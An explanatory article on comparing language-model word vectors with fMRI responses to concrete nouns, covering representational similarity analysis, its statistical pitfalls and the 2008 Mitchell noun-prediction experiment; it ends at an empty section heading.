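# Language model word representations and human brain responses to concrete nouns

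## Nouns in the scanner and nouns in the model

Researchers in neuroscience and computational linguistics compare how the human brain responds to words with how language models encode them. A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text, usually by predicting which words occur where. It represents a noun such as "hammer" as a list of numbers. When a person reads "hammer" in a brain scanner, the scanner also produces a list of numbers, each measuring how much the signal changes in one small block of the brain. Researchers test whether nouns with similar lists from the scanner also have similar lists from the model.

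Interest in the question has grown since Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, used word statistics from a huge collection of text to predict brain images for nouns. Neuroscientists hope that a good match between model and brain will help them work out how the brain stores knowledge about objects. Philosophers and AI researchers are interested because many language models learn only from text, and people have argued for decades about whether such a system can know what a hammer is. A match with the human brain looks, at first sight, like evidence that it can.

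### "Hammer" in the scanner

The usual scanning method is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. In *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010) used it to scan eleven adults as they read 60 printed nouns, five from each of twelve categories. The tools, for example, were "hammer", "chisel", "screwdriver", "pliers" and "saw". Before the session, each participant came up with a set of properties for every noun. In the scanner, each noun appeared for three seconds while the participant thought about the object's properties, followed by an X for seven seconds. Participants saw the whole list six times, in a different order each time.

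While someone thinks about a hammer, the neurons involved use more oxygen. Nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more oxygenated blood than the neurons need, so the proportion of haemoglobin without oxygen falls and the scanner's signal rises. According to a medical review, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, the signal dips very slightly for a second or two, peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, and takes roughly ten more seconds to recover. Just and colleagues therefore ignored the first four seconds after "hammer" appeared and averaged the four images taken over the next four seconds. By the review's timing, the response to one word has not quite faded when the next word appears. Changing the order of the nouns helps because "hammer" then does not follow the same noun every time.

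Each image consists of voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that here measured about 3 by 3 by 6 millimetres. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts the number of brain cells in a voxel at about a million. The 2010 experiment recorded 15,000 to 20,000 voxels per brain, and for each one the researchers calculated how much the signal differed from its level while the participant stared at the X. One showing of "hammer" gives one value per voxel, and researchers commonly average the values from all six showings. Mitchell and colleagues, whose participants saw the same 60 nouns with pictures, averaged the six showings and then subtracted the average image of all 60 nouns, which leaves what is particular to "hammer".

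The resulting list contains information about both the object and its printed name. Just and colleagues looked for groups of voxels whose activity rose and fell together across the 60 nouns. Activity in one group varied with how much people handle the object. "Hammer" had the fourth-highest score, behind "pliers", "saw" and "screwdriver", and the voxels lay close to areas that other experiments had found active when people grasp tools or mime using them. Activity in another group, mostly at the very back of the brain, varied with the length of the printed word, with a correlation of 0.90. Many later experiments remove some of the effect of the word's appearance by looking only at regions that earlier work has linked to language or meaning.

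fMRI is a blunt instrument for studying words, and a weak match with a model can come from the measurement as easily as from the model. The first trouble is speed. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a response related to meaning about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, as Abdou (2022), in *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language*, notes, whereas Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, put the time resolution of fMRI at three to six seconds. A single value per voxel lumps together reading the word, recognising it and then spending some seconds thinking about hammers.

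The signal is also indirect, since it comes from blood and not from neurons. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use separately in 40 people who did arithmetic and recalled memories. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant change in the ordinary fMRI signal, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. That figure is probably too high, because estimates of oxygen use in single voxels are noisy and vary a lot from person to person. Where the signal rose, oxygen use generally rose too, so the doubtful cases are mainly those where it fell. This is less of a problem for comparing nouns, because a voxel whose signal reliably drops for tools and not for buildings still separates the two, whatever its neurons are doing. But without further evidence, a high value doesn't show that the neurons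 worked harder on a word.

The brain data are also noisy, and much of the noise comes from people moving their heads. Across the nine participants in Mitchell and colleagues' study, the correlation between head motion and prediction accuracy was −0.66, so predictions tended to be worse for people who moved more. Just and colleagues kept eleven volunteers and excluded eight, two for moving too much and six because their voxels did not respond consistently from one showing to the next. The published results therefore describe people who give clean data. Abdou cites a 2013 argument by Bullinaria and Levy that the brain data are the main limit on this line of work, because the voxel patterns for different words are not distinct enough from each other.

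That helps explain why experimenters mostly use concrete nouns, the names of things one can see or touch. Anderson, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Visually Grounded and Textual Semantic Models Differentially Decode Brain Activity*, observed that earlier research had used almost nothing else. A participant can easily list properties of a hammer and think of the same ones six times. People have trouble doing this for "justice". Anderson and colleagues analysed an experiment whose nouns ranged from "justice" to "handcuffs", so its participants instead imagined a situation that went with each noun. Concrete nouns also fall into obvious categories, which makes it easy to balance a list, and researchers already know a fair amount about which brain areas respond to grasping, eating and places. But a result about "hammer" and "lettuce" may not hold for "justice", and is even less likely to hold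 for a word like "although".

### "Hammer" in the model

A language model learns about "hammer" from the words that occur around it. The linguist J. R. Firth expressed the underlying idea as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In ordinary text, "hammer" appears near "nail", "wood" and "hit", and "mallet" appears near roughly the same words. A program that records these patterns carefully enough will treat the two words as similar, even though it has only text to learn from.

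Just and colleagues applied latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses counts of which words appear in which texts, to their own 60 nouns. They measured how close each noun lay to a string of words that included "tool", "grip" and "handle". This closeness correlated at 0.70 with the noun's score on the manipulation factor from the brain data. They chose the string to fit a factor they had already found, so the result is more an illustration than a test, but it shows why people went on to try better models.

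Two of the best-known methods, word2vec and GloVe, produce one fixed list of numbers, or vector, for each word. The version of word2vec that Anderson and colleagues used goes through a text word by word, adjusting each word's vector to better predict the neighbouring words. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. GloVe achieves a similar result using a table of how often words occur near each other. Anderson and colleagues trained their word2vec model on Wikipedia and gave each word 300 numbers. None of the 300 has a label such as "heavy" or "made of metal", and a single number usually means little on its own.

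A fixed vector represents every use of a word. The same 300 numbers cover "hammer" as a tool, a part of a piano, a heavy ball that athletes throw and a verb. *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (2024) describes such a vector as an average over all the word's uses. The person in the scanner, by contrast, has just been thinking about the tool.

Newer models produce a different vector for each occurrence of a word. Google trained BERT to fill in words hidden from sentences, using the words on both sides. Meta trained Llama to predict the next word from the words before it. In both, the vector for "hammer" in "the carpenter dropped the hammer" differs from the one in "the house went under the hammer". These differences follow meaning to a good extent. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense.

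These models also work in stages, called layers. The first layer starts from a fixed vector for "hammer", and each layer after that mixes in information from the other words and passes on a new vector. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The *Primer* notes that BERT's earlier layers gain information about the context but lose some about the word's own identity, which later layers recover.

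So anyone who wants a model's representation of "hammer" has to choose a layer. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, compared every layer with the brain and reported the one that matched best. This common practice is convenient, but it gives a model with 32 layers more chances to score well by luck than a model with 12. Bavaresco and colleagues also left out commercial models whose owners do not give access to the layers. This kind of comparison requires that access, so it relies on open models.

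Researchers must also choose what text to give the model. BERT and similar models are trained on sentences and rarely see a word alone, so "hammer" by itself is an unusual input. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) reports that vectors from lone words perform "dismally" on the standard tests of word vectors. One remedy is to average a word's vector over many real sentences that contain it. Another is to put the word into a template that adds as little meaning as possible. In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) used templates such as "Someone mentioned the hammer" and averaged the noun's vectors across them. The averaged vectors matched the brain responses better than vectors from lone words did.

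In many noun experiments, the person sees a bare word while the model gets a short, nearly empty sentence. Adding the sentence is reasonable because a person brings a lifetime of context to the word, and a model given only the word has none. But the researcher chooses the template's wording, and the score depends partly on that choice.

### Two lists that do not line up

A scan gives thousands of voxel values for "hammer", while a model gives a vector of 300, 768 or 4,096 numbers. Even if the two lists were the same length, there would be no reason for the fortieth voxel to correspond to the fortieth number in the vector. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry* that the same problem arises between two people, whose brains do not correspond voxel for voxel. To compare the lists directly, a researcher first has to work out which voxel goes with which number,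 and that usually takes extra data.

One way to compare the brain with the model is to train a regression that predicts each voxel from the model's numbers, and Mitchell and colleagues did a version of this. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend another method, representational similarity analysis, which doesn't require learning a link between the two. Researchers calculate how much the brain's pattern for each noun differs from its pattern for every other noun, such as "hammer" from "saw" and "hammer" from "lettuce". They do the same with the model's numbers, which gives one table of distances for the brain and one for the model. Both tables cover the same pairs of nouns, so researchers can correlate them even though the brain and the model use different units.

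This preserves the relations between the nouns. It is unclear whether a match between the model's distances and the brain's shows that the model has some grasp of what the nouns mean. Karamolegkou and colleagues reviewed more than 30 studies that use various methods to compare language models with brain recordings, and judged the evidence "ambiguous", with some grounds for optimism.

Optimists argue that much of knowing what "hammer" means is knowing how hammers relate to saws, nails and lettuces. If so, a model that represents the same relations as a human brain would understand at least part of what people understand. Sceptics reply that two systems can sort nouns in the same way for shallow reasons, and *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) traces part of the match between models and people's judgments of single words to how concrete the words are.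 Sceptics add that even an accurate table of distances between words does not connect the word "hammer" to an actual hammer.

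## Comparing two tables of distances: the off-diagonal correlation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) grew out of a 1970 proposal in psychology by Shepard and Chipman that mental representations share a pattern of relations with the world. The representation of a square need not be square, but if a square looks more like a rectangle than a star, its representation should be closer to the rectangle's than to the star's. They called this a "second-order isomorphism", meaning a match between two sets of relations, even where the related things have nothing in common.

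Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the idea into a method for comparing brain recordings with computer models, with behaviour and across species. The method keeps only the distances, so it doesn't require matching voxels to a model's numbers. They tried it on fMRI responses to pictures of objects, comparing two visual areas with models that ranged from simple to elaborate. The procedure is the same for words.

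### From two lists to one number

The analysis starts with two lists of numbers for each noun, one from the brain and one from the model. The brain list usually covers only the voxels in one region, and the model list is the vector from one layer.

Researchers then calculate a distance between every two nouns. The usual choice for word vectors is cosine distance, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and depends only on the angle between arrows. For two lists a and b, it is 1 − (a·b)/(|a||b|), where a·b is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and |a| is the length of the arrow. For example, if a region had only two voxels, "hammer" might produce the values 3 and 4, and "saw" 4 and 3. The products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If "lettuce" produced 4 and −3, its distance from "hammer" would be 1. Doubling the response to "hammer",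 to 6 and 8, changes neither distance because the arrow still points in the same direction.

The main alternative to cosine distance is correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two lists. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting each list's average from that list, so it also ignores any increase in signal that a noun causes equally in every voxel. He, Boudewyn and colleagues note in *Neural Correlates of Word Representation Vectors in Natural Language Processing Models* that the two measures are nearly identical for word vectors. The measures can differ more for voxels, since a whole region may respond strongly to every word. Bavaresco and colleagues used cosine distance for both the brain and the models.

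The distances go into a square table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with the same nouns in the same order down the side and along the top. The cell for "hammer" and "saw" holds the same number as the cell for "saw" and "hammer", so half of the table repeats the other half. The cells on the diagonal compare each noun with itself and hold zeros. Without the repeats and the diagonal, n nouns give n(n−1)/2 off-diagonal elements, one for each pair of different nouns. The 60 nouns of the 2008 and 2010 experiments make 1,770 pairs, a list of 180 words makes 16,110, and a list of 320 makes 51,040.

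The last step is to write the off-diagonal elements of each RDM as one long column and correlate the two columns. Researchers mostly use the Spearman correlation, which ranks the distances in each column from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks. It runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) recommends ranks because nobody knows how distances between patterns of neural activity translate into distances between fMRI patterns. If a model puts "hammer" twice as far from "lettuce" as from "saw", the brain distance to "lettuce" only has to be larger than the distance to "saw", not twice as large, for the order to match. Researchers use the term "brain alignment" for this correlation and for other measures of the match between a model and the brain.

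Four nouns are enough to work through the whole calculation. The distances here are invented:

| Pair | Model distance | Model rank | Brain distance | Brain rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| hammer–saw | 0.30 | 2 | 0.70 | 2 |
| cat–hammer | 0.70 | 3 | 0.95 | 6 |
| dog–hammer | 0.80 | 4 | 0.90 | 5 |
| cat–saw | 0.85 | 5 | 0.80 | 3 |
| dog–saw | 0.90 | 6 | 0.85 | 4 |

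The ranks differ by 0, 0, 3, 1, 2 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 18. With six pairs and no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/(6 × 35), or 0.49. In both the model and the brain, the two animals are closest together and the two tools are next. The order of the mixed pairs differs, and "cat" and "hammer" are the closest mixed pair in the model but the furthest apart in the brain.

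### What to do with the diagonal

Adding the four diagonal cells to the six pairs would raise the example's correlation from 0.49 to 0.88. These cells are zero in both RDMs, and zero is the smallest value in each, so they agree perfectly. The increase is not evidence about the nouns, because every RDM has zeros on its diagonal.

The inflation from including the diagonal cells shrinks as the list of nouns grows. With the diagonal included and each pair counted once, two unrelated RDMs would correlate at about 0.10 for 60 nouns and about 0.03 for 180. This matters because many published correlations for words are about 0.10 or lower.

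Ritchie, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2017) simulated this mistake in *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* and got "convincing looking, but entirely illusory" correlations between unrelated data sets. They suspected the same mistake in a published study of whether simple image properties explain why parts of the visual system respond to particular categories of object.

The diagonal does carry information when the researcher calculates distances between independent scans. If participants see each noun six times, the researcher can average the responses to the odd-numbered showings and to the even-numbered showings, then measure the distance from each odd pattern to each even pattern. "Hammer" now has a nonzero distance from itself, because the two patterns contain different noise. If that distance is much smaller than the distances from "hammer" to other nouns, the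 region responds to "hammer" consistently. Otherwise, the region's pattern for "hammer" is mostly noise, and so are the other distances in that row.

Ritchie and his co-authors therefore recommend calculating the diagonal to check how reliable the RDM is, but excluding it when comparing RDMs. A reliable region has small distances on its diagonal, and the model's diagonal is zero by definition. Including both diagonals would raise the model's correlation with the brain data simply because the scan was reliable.

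Independent scans also help with the off-diagonal elements. Noise pushes two patterns apart even when the underlying responses are identical, so ordinary distances are too large on average. Nili and colleagues avoid this by using half of the data to find the combination of voxels that best separates each pair of nouns, then testing how well it separates them in the other half. If the region doesn't distinguish the nouns, the result averages zero.

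### Taking out the obvious

Lists of concrete nouns usually come in categories, and a model's distances can correlate well with the brain distances just by separating those categories. In the example, a table that assigns distance 0 to two animals or two tools, and distance 1 to an animal and a tool, has a correlation of 0.83 with the brain distances, compared with 0.49 for the model's six graded distances.

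Part of that advantage comes from the way the Spearman correlation treats ties. The labelling gives the four mixed pairs the same distance, so it can't put them in the wrong order. Nili and colleagues showed that this can be misleading by simulating brain data from a known RDM. Under Spearman, two crude category tables scored significantly higher than the RDM that had generated the data.

They recommend another measure, Kendall's tau-a, whenever such tables are among the candidates. For every two pairs of nouns, it checks whether the two RDMs put them in the same order. The score is the number of matches minus the number of conflicts, divided by the total number of comparisons, including ties. The example has 15 comparisons. The model orders ten the same way as the brain and five the opposite way, which gives 0.33. The labelling matches the brain on eight and has ties on the other seven,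 which gives 0.53, so it still scores higher than the model, but by a smaller margin.

The mix of nouns also limits how strongly a category labelling can correlate with a brain RDM. In the 60-noun list, which has five nouns in each of twelve categories, only 120 of the 1,770 pairs share a category. If the brain RDM has no ties, the labelling can reach a Spearman correlation of at most 0.44. The limit is higher for a list with fewer, larger categories.

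To find out whether a model matches the brain beyond the categories, researchers use a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what both RDMs share with a third one. In the example, the model and the brain correlate at 0.49, and each correlates with the labelling at 0.83. The partial correlation is (0.49 − 0.83 × 0.83) / (1 − 0.83 × 0.83), which is −0.64. So once the animal–tool division is removed, the model's ordering of the pairs tends to be the reverse of the brain's. The original correlation of 0.49 came entirely from that division. With six pairs, −0.64 is only an illustration, but the same reversal can happen with thousands of pairs.

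Published studies don't all do this calculation in the same way. Bavaresco and colleagues tested whether a model trained on images and text matches the brain in ways that its language-only counterpart doesn't explain. They fitted a straight line predicting the first model's distances from the second's, then took the Spearman correlation between the residuals and the unadjusted brain distances. This is a semipartial correlation, and in the example it gives −0.26 instead of −0.64. Readers comparing two "partial" figures need to know which version each study used.

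### Thousands of pairs from a few dozen words

A standard significance test for a correlation assumes that the observations are independent, but the distances in an RDM are not. Each of 60 nouns takes part in 59 pairs, so if the participant coughed whenever "hammer" appeared, all 59 distances involving "hammer" would be distorted. The 1,770 distances come from only 60 responses, and treating them as 1,770 independent observations makes weak results look strong.

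The usual remedy is to shuffle the words. The researcher leaves the model's RDM unchanged and randomly reassigns the word labels of the brain's RDM, so that the row and column for "hammer" might now carry the label "lettuce". Each word's row and column must move together, because shuffling individual cells would produce tables that no set of brain responses could generate. Shuffling labels preserves all the distances in the table and breaks only the link between the brain's distances and the model's. The researcher repeats the shuffle thousands of times, recalculating the correlation each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real data did.

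*Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compared fMRI responses to objects with people's judgments of how similar the objects are, and it used 10,000 shuffles for this reason. The technique is still standard. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkey visual neurons, also used 10,000 shuffles, but it shuffled neurons instead of words.

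Statisticians call this procedure the Mantel test. Mantel introduced it in 1967 to test whether cancer cases cluster in both space and time, and it later spread through ecology and genetics.

Four nouns allow only 24 ways of assigning the labels, so the test for the worked example can use all of them. Eight give a correlation of 0.49 or more, so the p-value is 8/24, or 0.33. Those eight are exactly the assignments that keep the two animals together and the two tools together. A textbook table that treats the six pairs as independent would give about 0.18. Neither value is statistically significant, but wrongly assuming independence nearly halves the p-value. Nili and colleagues say the test needs at least seven items, and their software requires 20.

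Shuffling is fair only if the words are interchangeable, a limitation that matters for lists of nouns. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated two unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly across 50 places on a map. Nearby places had similar values of both, so the two tables of distances tended to agree. Shuffling the places destroyed this smoothness, which made the unshuffled data look exceptional by comparison. In the simulations with the strongest smoothness, the false positive rate was 25 to 40% instead of the intended 5%, and it rose to as much as 55% with 200 places.

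Nouns fall into categories, such as tools. Tools resemble each other in weight, in where people keep them and in how often newspapers mention them, so distances based on any of these properties will tend to agree. If a list contains many such categories, a significant Mantel test shows that the two RDMs have some structure in common, but that structure might be no more than the categories.

A partial Mantel test, which shuffles labels in the same way but uses the partial correlation, does not solve this. When Guillot and Rousset used the distances on the map as the third table, there was still a large excess of false positives. A straight-line adjustment leaves some of the smoothness in both tables. For nouns, a partial correlation above zero is therefore good evidence of something beyond the categories only if the third RDM describes the categories well.

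Nili and colleagues point out that shuffling labels also can't show whether one model matches the brain better than another. Shuffling simulates the case where a model and the brain are unrelated, but comparing models means testing whether two models that are both related to the brain match it equally well. To compare ten models, Bavaresco and colleagues used shuffled data as a baseline for zero correlation and a Fisher test for the differences between models. The Fisher test transforms each correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of roughly 1/√(N − 3) for N independent observations.

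Whether a difference between two small correlations is significant depends on the sample size, N. If the 16,110 pairs from 180 words count as independent, a difference of about 0.02 is enough for significance at the 5% level, or about 0.04 after correcting for the 45 comparisons made for each brain network in each condition. If only the 180 words count, the difference has to be about 0.21 even without the correction. The right threshold probably lies somewhere in between, and several of the reported differences between models would fail a test at the stricter end.

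The usual form of the Fisher test also assumes that the two correlations come from separate data, whereas here both models are compared with the same brain RDM. This makes the test too conservative, but it is the smaller of the two errors. If the two models' RDMs correlate at 0.5, the real uncertainty about the difference between their correlations with the brain RDM is only about 30% smaller than the test's estimate.

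Nili and colleagues prefer to calculate each model's correlation separately for every participant and then check whether one model's correlation is consistently higher across participants. This requires about 12 participants. With fewer, they resample the words at random and see how much the difference between the models' correlations varies, a procedure they describe as slightly optimistic.

### Averaging over participants, and the noise ceiling

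Bavaresco and colleagues had 16 participants, enough for the participant-by-participant test, but they averaged the brain RDMs into one because the individual data were very noisy. RSA makes averaging easy because the cell for "hammer" and "saw" means the same thing in every participant's RDM.

Averaging participants' RDMs raises a model's score a good deal because it cancels part of the noise. Suppose that every participant's RDM consists of the same underlying distances plus independent noise, that the RDMs of any two participants correlate at 0.10, and that a model correlates at 0.30 with the underlying distances. The model will correlate at about 0.09 with a single participant's RDM and about 0.24 with the average of 16.

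However, averaging RDMs across participants hides differences between them. If half of the participants thought of "hammer" mainly as a tool and half as a weapon, the average would describe neither group. A result for an averaged RDM also shows only that the model matches this group of people. Showing that it would match others requires a test across participants.

Noise lowers every correlation, so a raw score means little without an estimate of the noise ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect model would reach given the noise in the data. Nobody has a perfect model, so Nili and colleagues estimate a range for the ceiling from the participants' data.

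The upper end of the range comes from ranking each participant's distances, averaging the ranks over all participants, and correlating this average with each individual RDM. This is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. The lower end comes from correlating each participant's RDM with the average of everyone else's. This is too low because the average of a limited number of people is still noisy. With the 16 imaginary participants above, the range would run from about 0.25 to 0.40, and a perfect model would score 0.32. The example model's 0.09 is about 30% of that score.

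The ceiling has to match the way the researchers calculated the score. The range of 0.25 to 0.40 applies to the average of the model's correlations with each participant's RDM. The model's correlation with the averaged RDM is 0.24, which is again 30% of the ceiling for that RDM, about 0.80. Comparing 0.24 with the single-participant range would make the model look almost perfect.

Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling. If the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they recommend getting better data, because the existing data aren't good enough to show what is still wrong with the model.

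This is sound advice, but the ceiling measures everything participants' responses have in common, including more than meaning. Just and colleagues found voxels whose activity tracked the length of the printed word. These voxels would make participants' RDMs similar even if no one thought about what the words meant. A model that captured meaning perfectly but ignored word length would therefore stay below the ceiling.

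The analysis itself can add structure that participants share. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual way of estimating fMRI patterns, by fitting a regression to the recorded signal, introduces false structure into the table of similarities. If all participants see the nouns in the same order, some of this false structure will probably be the same for everyone and raise the ceiling too. Varying the order between participants should reduce the problem.

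He and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people listened to Sherlock Holmes stories, took the 100 most frequent words, and compared the distances for the resulting 4,950 word pairs with those from two language models. They used the correlation between the two models, both trained on text, as a different benchmark for the highest correlation one might expect between brain and model. It is a poor substitute for a noise ceiling because noise in the scalp recordings lowers the correlation between brain and model but not the one between the two models, so even a perfect model of the brain could fall well below the benchmark.

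### What a correlation of 0.2 amounts to

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of ranks that the other accounts for, which is 4% for a correlation of 0.2. Suppose we pick two pairs of nouns at random, say hammer–saw and dog–lettuce, and check which pair is closer together in each RDM. If the RDMs are unrelated, the same pair will be closer in both 50 times in 100. If the distances have roughly bell-shaped distributions, this rises to about 53 times at a Spearman correlation of 0.1, 57 at 0.2 and 67 at 0.48.

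A correlation of 0.2 is weak, but whether it is a weak result for the model depends on the ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the data. A model at 0.2 has captured most of what the data can show if the ceiling is 0.25, but little if it is 0.8.

For the same reason, one can't rank models by raw values from different datasets. Bavaresco and colleagues tested VisualBERT, a model trained on images together with text, on two sets of brain responses from the same participants to the same 180 words. In visual areas, its correlation was 0.09 when people had read the words in sentences and 0.48 when they had seen the words with pictures. They attribute the generally higher scores with pictures to a clearer signal, since the participants' responses resembled each other more. VisualBERT also received the pictures as input, so some of the gap may come from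 the model. Either way, a score of 0.15 with pictures would not mean that a language-only model was better than one that scored 0.08 with sentences.

A correlation of 0.2 in one study may well represent a closer match than 0.4 in another, because studies differ in their methods and word lists. One team averages RDMs over 16 people, while another averages the scores of nine. One list has twelve small categories and another has two large ones. Teams also choose different brain regions and distance measures, and many report only the best of a model's layers.

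Statistical significance does not measure the size of a match. If the 16,110 pairs were treated as independent, a correlation of 0.016 would pass the 5% threshold. Even with a proper shuffling test, a significant result shows only that some match exists. Nili and colleagues call this "a very low bar" for an account of how the brain represents anything, and many different models will pass it in the same region.

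Comparing rival RDMs with the same brain data is more informative. Carota, Nili and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct fronto-temporal substrates of distributional and taxonomic similarity among words*, scanned 23 people as they silently read 96 words, half nouns for tools, animals and foods and half verbs. They built one RDM from word2vec, which reflects the contexts in which words appear in text, and another from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that "snake" and "moose" are similar because both are vertebrates.

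They then moved a sphere with a 10-millimetre radius through each person's grey matter and compared the local brain RDM with the word2vec and WordNet RDMs. Word2vec matched best in the inferior frontal gyrus, at the front of the left hemisphere. WordNet matched best further back, in the posterior middle temporal gyrus, and both matched the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe. Because the people, words and scanner were the same for both RDMs, these differences are better evidence of the kind of information each region holds than either correlation alone.

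## Sixty concrete nouns, 2008

RSA describes how well two sets of distances agree. The experiment behind much of the research on nouns was more ambitious. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to predict the brain image for a noun from how people use it in writing, without any existing scans for that noun.

Nine healthy, college-age adults took part. In the scanner they saw 60 line drawings of objects, each labelled with its noun, and thought about the object's properties. Five nouns came from each of twelve categories, such as tools, vegetables, insects and parts of buildings.

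### Predicting "celery"

The researchers picked 25 verbs by hand to describe the nouns. Six are about perceiving things ("see", "hear", "listen", "touch", "taste" and "smell"), nine about handling or changing them ("lift", "push", "rub", "manipulate", "move", "fill", "open", "clean" and "break") and six about getting around ("run", "drive", "ride", "enter", "approach" and "near"). The other four are "eat", "wear", "say" and "fear". They based this choice on a conjecture in neuroscience that the brain's knowledge of objects depends heavily on sensing and movement.

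Mitchell and colleagues then counted how often each noun occurred with each verb in a trillion-word text collection from Google. They counted three forms of each verb, such as "taste", "tastes" and "tasted", but left out "saw" as a form of "see" because it is also one of the 60 nouns. They scaled each noun's 25 counts so that their squares add up to 1, which stops common nouns from getting larger numbers than rare ones.

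The largest values for "celery" are 0.84 for "eat", 0.35 for "taste" and 0.32 for "fill". Their squares add up to 0.93, so the other 22 verbs contribute very little.

The next step turns these numbers into brain activity. The predicted activity of voxel v for a noun w is a weighted sum:

y_v(w) = c_v1 f_1(w) + c_v2 f_2(w) + … + c_v25 f_25(w)

Here f_i(w) is the noun's value for verb i, and c_vi is a weight for how strongly verb i raises or lowers activity in that voxel. The f values come from text and are the same for every voxel. The researchers fit the weights separately for each participant, using regression on the scans of other nouns.

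Suppose one voxel has a weight of 1.2 for "eat", 0.5 for "taste" and −0.4 for "fill" (these weights are invented). Its predicted activity for "celery" is 0.84 × 1.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 − 0.32 × 0.4, or about 1.06, plus small amounts for the other verbs. Repeating this for every voxel produces a complete predicted image. This is an encoding model, meaning one that predicts voxel activity from a description of the stimulus.

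### Matching nouns to images

To test the model, Mitchell and colleagues left out two nouns, say "celery" and "airplane", and estimated the weights from the other 58. They predicted an image for each left-out noun and compared the predictions with the real images, using cosine similarity over the 500 voxels that had responded most consistently. The model passed if the correct pairing was more similar overall than the swapped one. They repeated this for all 1,770 pairs of nouns in each of the nine participants.

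Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and a score of 0.62 or more was statistically significant for a single participant. The nine participants' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, with a mean of 0.77.

The test is somewhat lenient because it adds the similarities for both nouns. The pairing can count as correct even if the predicted image for "airplane" looks more like the real image for "celery", as long as the prediction for "celery" is good enough to compensate. Bullinaria and Levy (2013), in *Limiting Factors for Mapping Corpus-Based Semantic Representations to Brain Activity*, reran the experiment with a slightly different regression and scored each noun separately, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

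Mitchell and colleagues also ran more difficult versions of the test. When both nouns came from the same category, such as "celery" and "corn", the mean accuracy was only 0.62, and just three of the nine participants scored higher than that. In another version, they removed every noun that shared a category with either test noun, so the model had to predict "celery" without any data on vegetables. Its accuracy was 0.70. They also had the model rank 1,001 candidate nouns by how well they matched a brain image. On average the correct noun ranked higher than 72% of the list, or about 280th.

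The hand-picked verbs did much better than arbitrary words. Mitchell and colleagues drew 115 random sets of 25 words from the 5,000 most frequent words in the collection, excluding the 500 most common, and built a model from each set. These models had a mean accuracy of 0.60, and the best reached 0.68.

Some verbs also had high weights in brain areas related to their meanings. The "eat" weights were high in an area other researchers had linked to taste, the "push" weights in an area linked to planning movements, and the "run" weights in an area linked to seeing bodies move. These patterns appeared in the average over all nine participants. Others, such as a link between "touch" and the brain's touch area, appeared in only some participants. The weights were also high in frontal regions that have no direct role in sensing or moving.

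### Why regression and RSA can disagree

An encoding model can change the importance of each feature, but RSA can't. Suppose "celery" has a count of 1 for "eat" and 3 for "move", "corn" has 1 and 0, and "hammer" has 0 and 3. The cosine distance is 0.05 between "celery" and "hammer" and 0.68 between "celery" and "corn", so RSA would treat celery as much more similar to a hammer than to corn. If the voxels respond only to whether something is food, a regression will give "move" a weight of zero and predict the same response to "celery" and "corn".

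Anderson, Bruni and colleagues (2013) found, in *Of words, eyes and brains*, that the verb features that had predicted brain images well gave distances between nouns that barely resembled the brain's. They applied RSA to the 2008 scans, using the 51 nouns for which they could also build a model from photographs. The RDM from the 25 verbs had a correlation of 0.07 with the whole-brain RDM, which was not significant. A text model that counted the words within two places of each noun reached 0.13. When they averaged the nouns in each category and compared only the categories, the verbs reached 0.17, again not significant, and the other text model reached 0.44.

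The two kinds of score are also on different scales. Guessing scores 0.50 on the matching test and 0 on a correlation, so 0.77 is less impressive than it looks beside an RSA result of 0.2. Mitchell and colleagues calculated correlations between predicted and actual activity for individual voxels. Their map of the most accurately predicted areas includes voxels with correlations as low as 0.28 for one participant and 0.14 for the average of all nine.

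With only 58 nouns, a regression that reweights vectors of 300 numbers can match the scans perfectly by fitting their noise, and it then predicts new nouns less accurately. Bullinaria and Levy dealt with this by adding a penalty for large weights. Anderson and colleagues chose RSA partly because it let them compare models of very different sizes without correcting for this problem.

### Printed words and three factors

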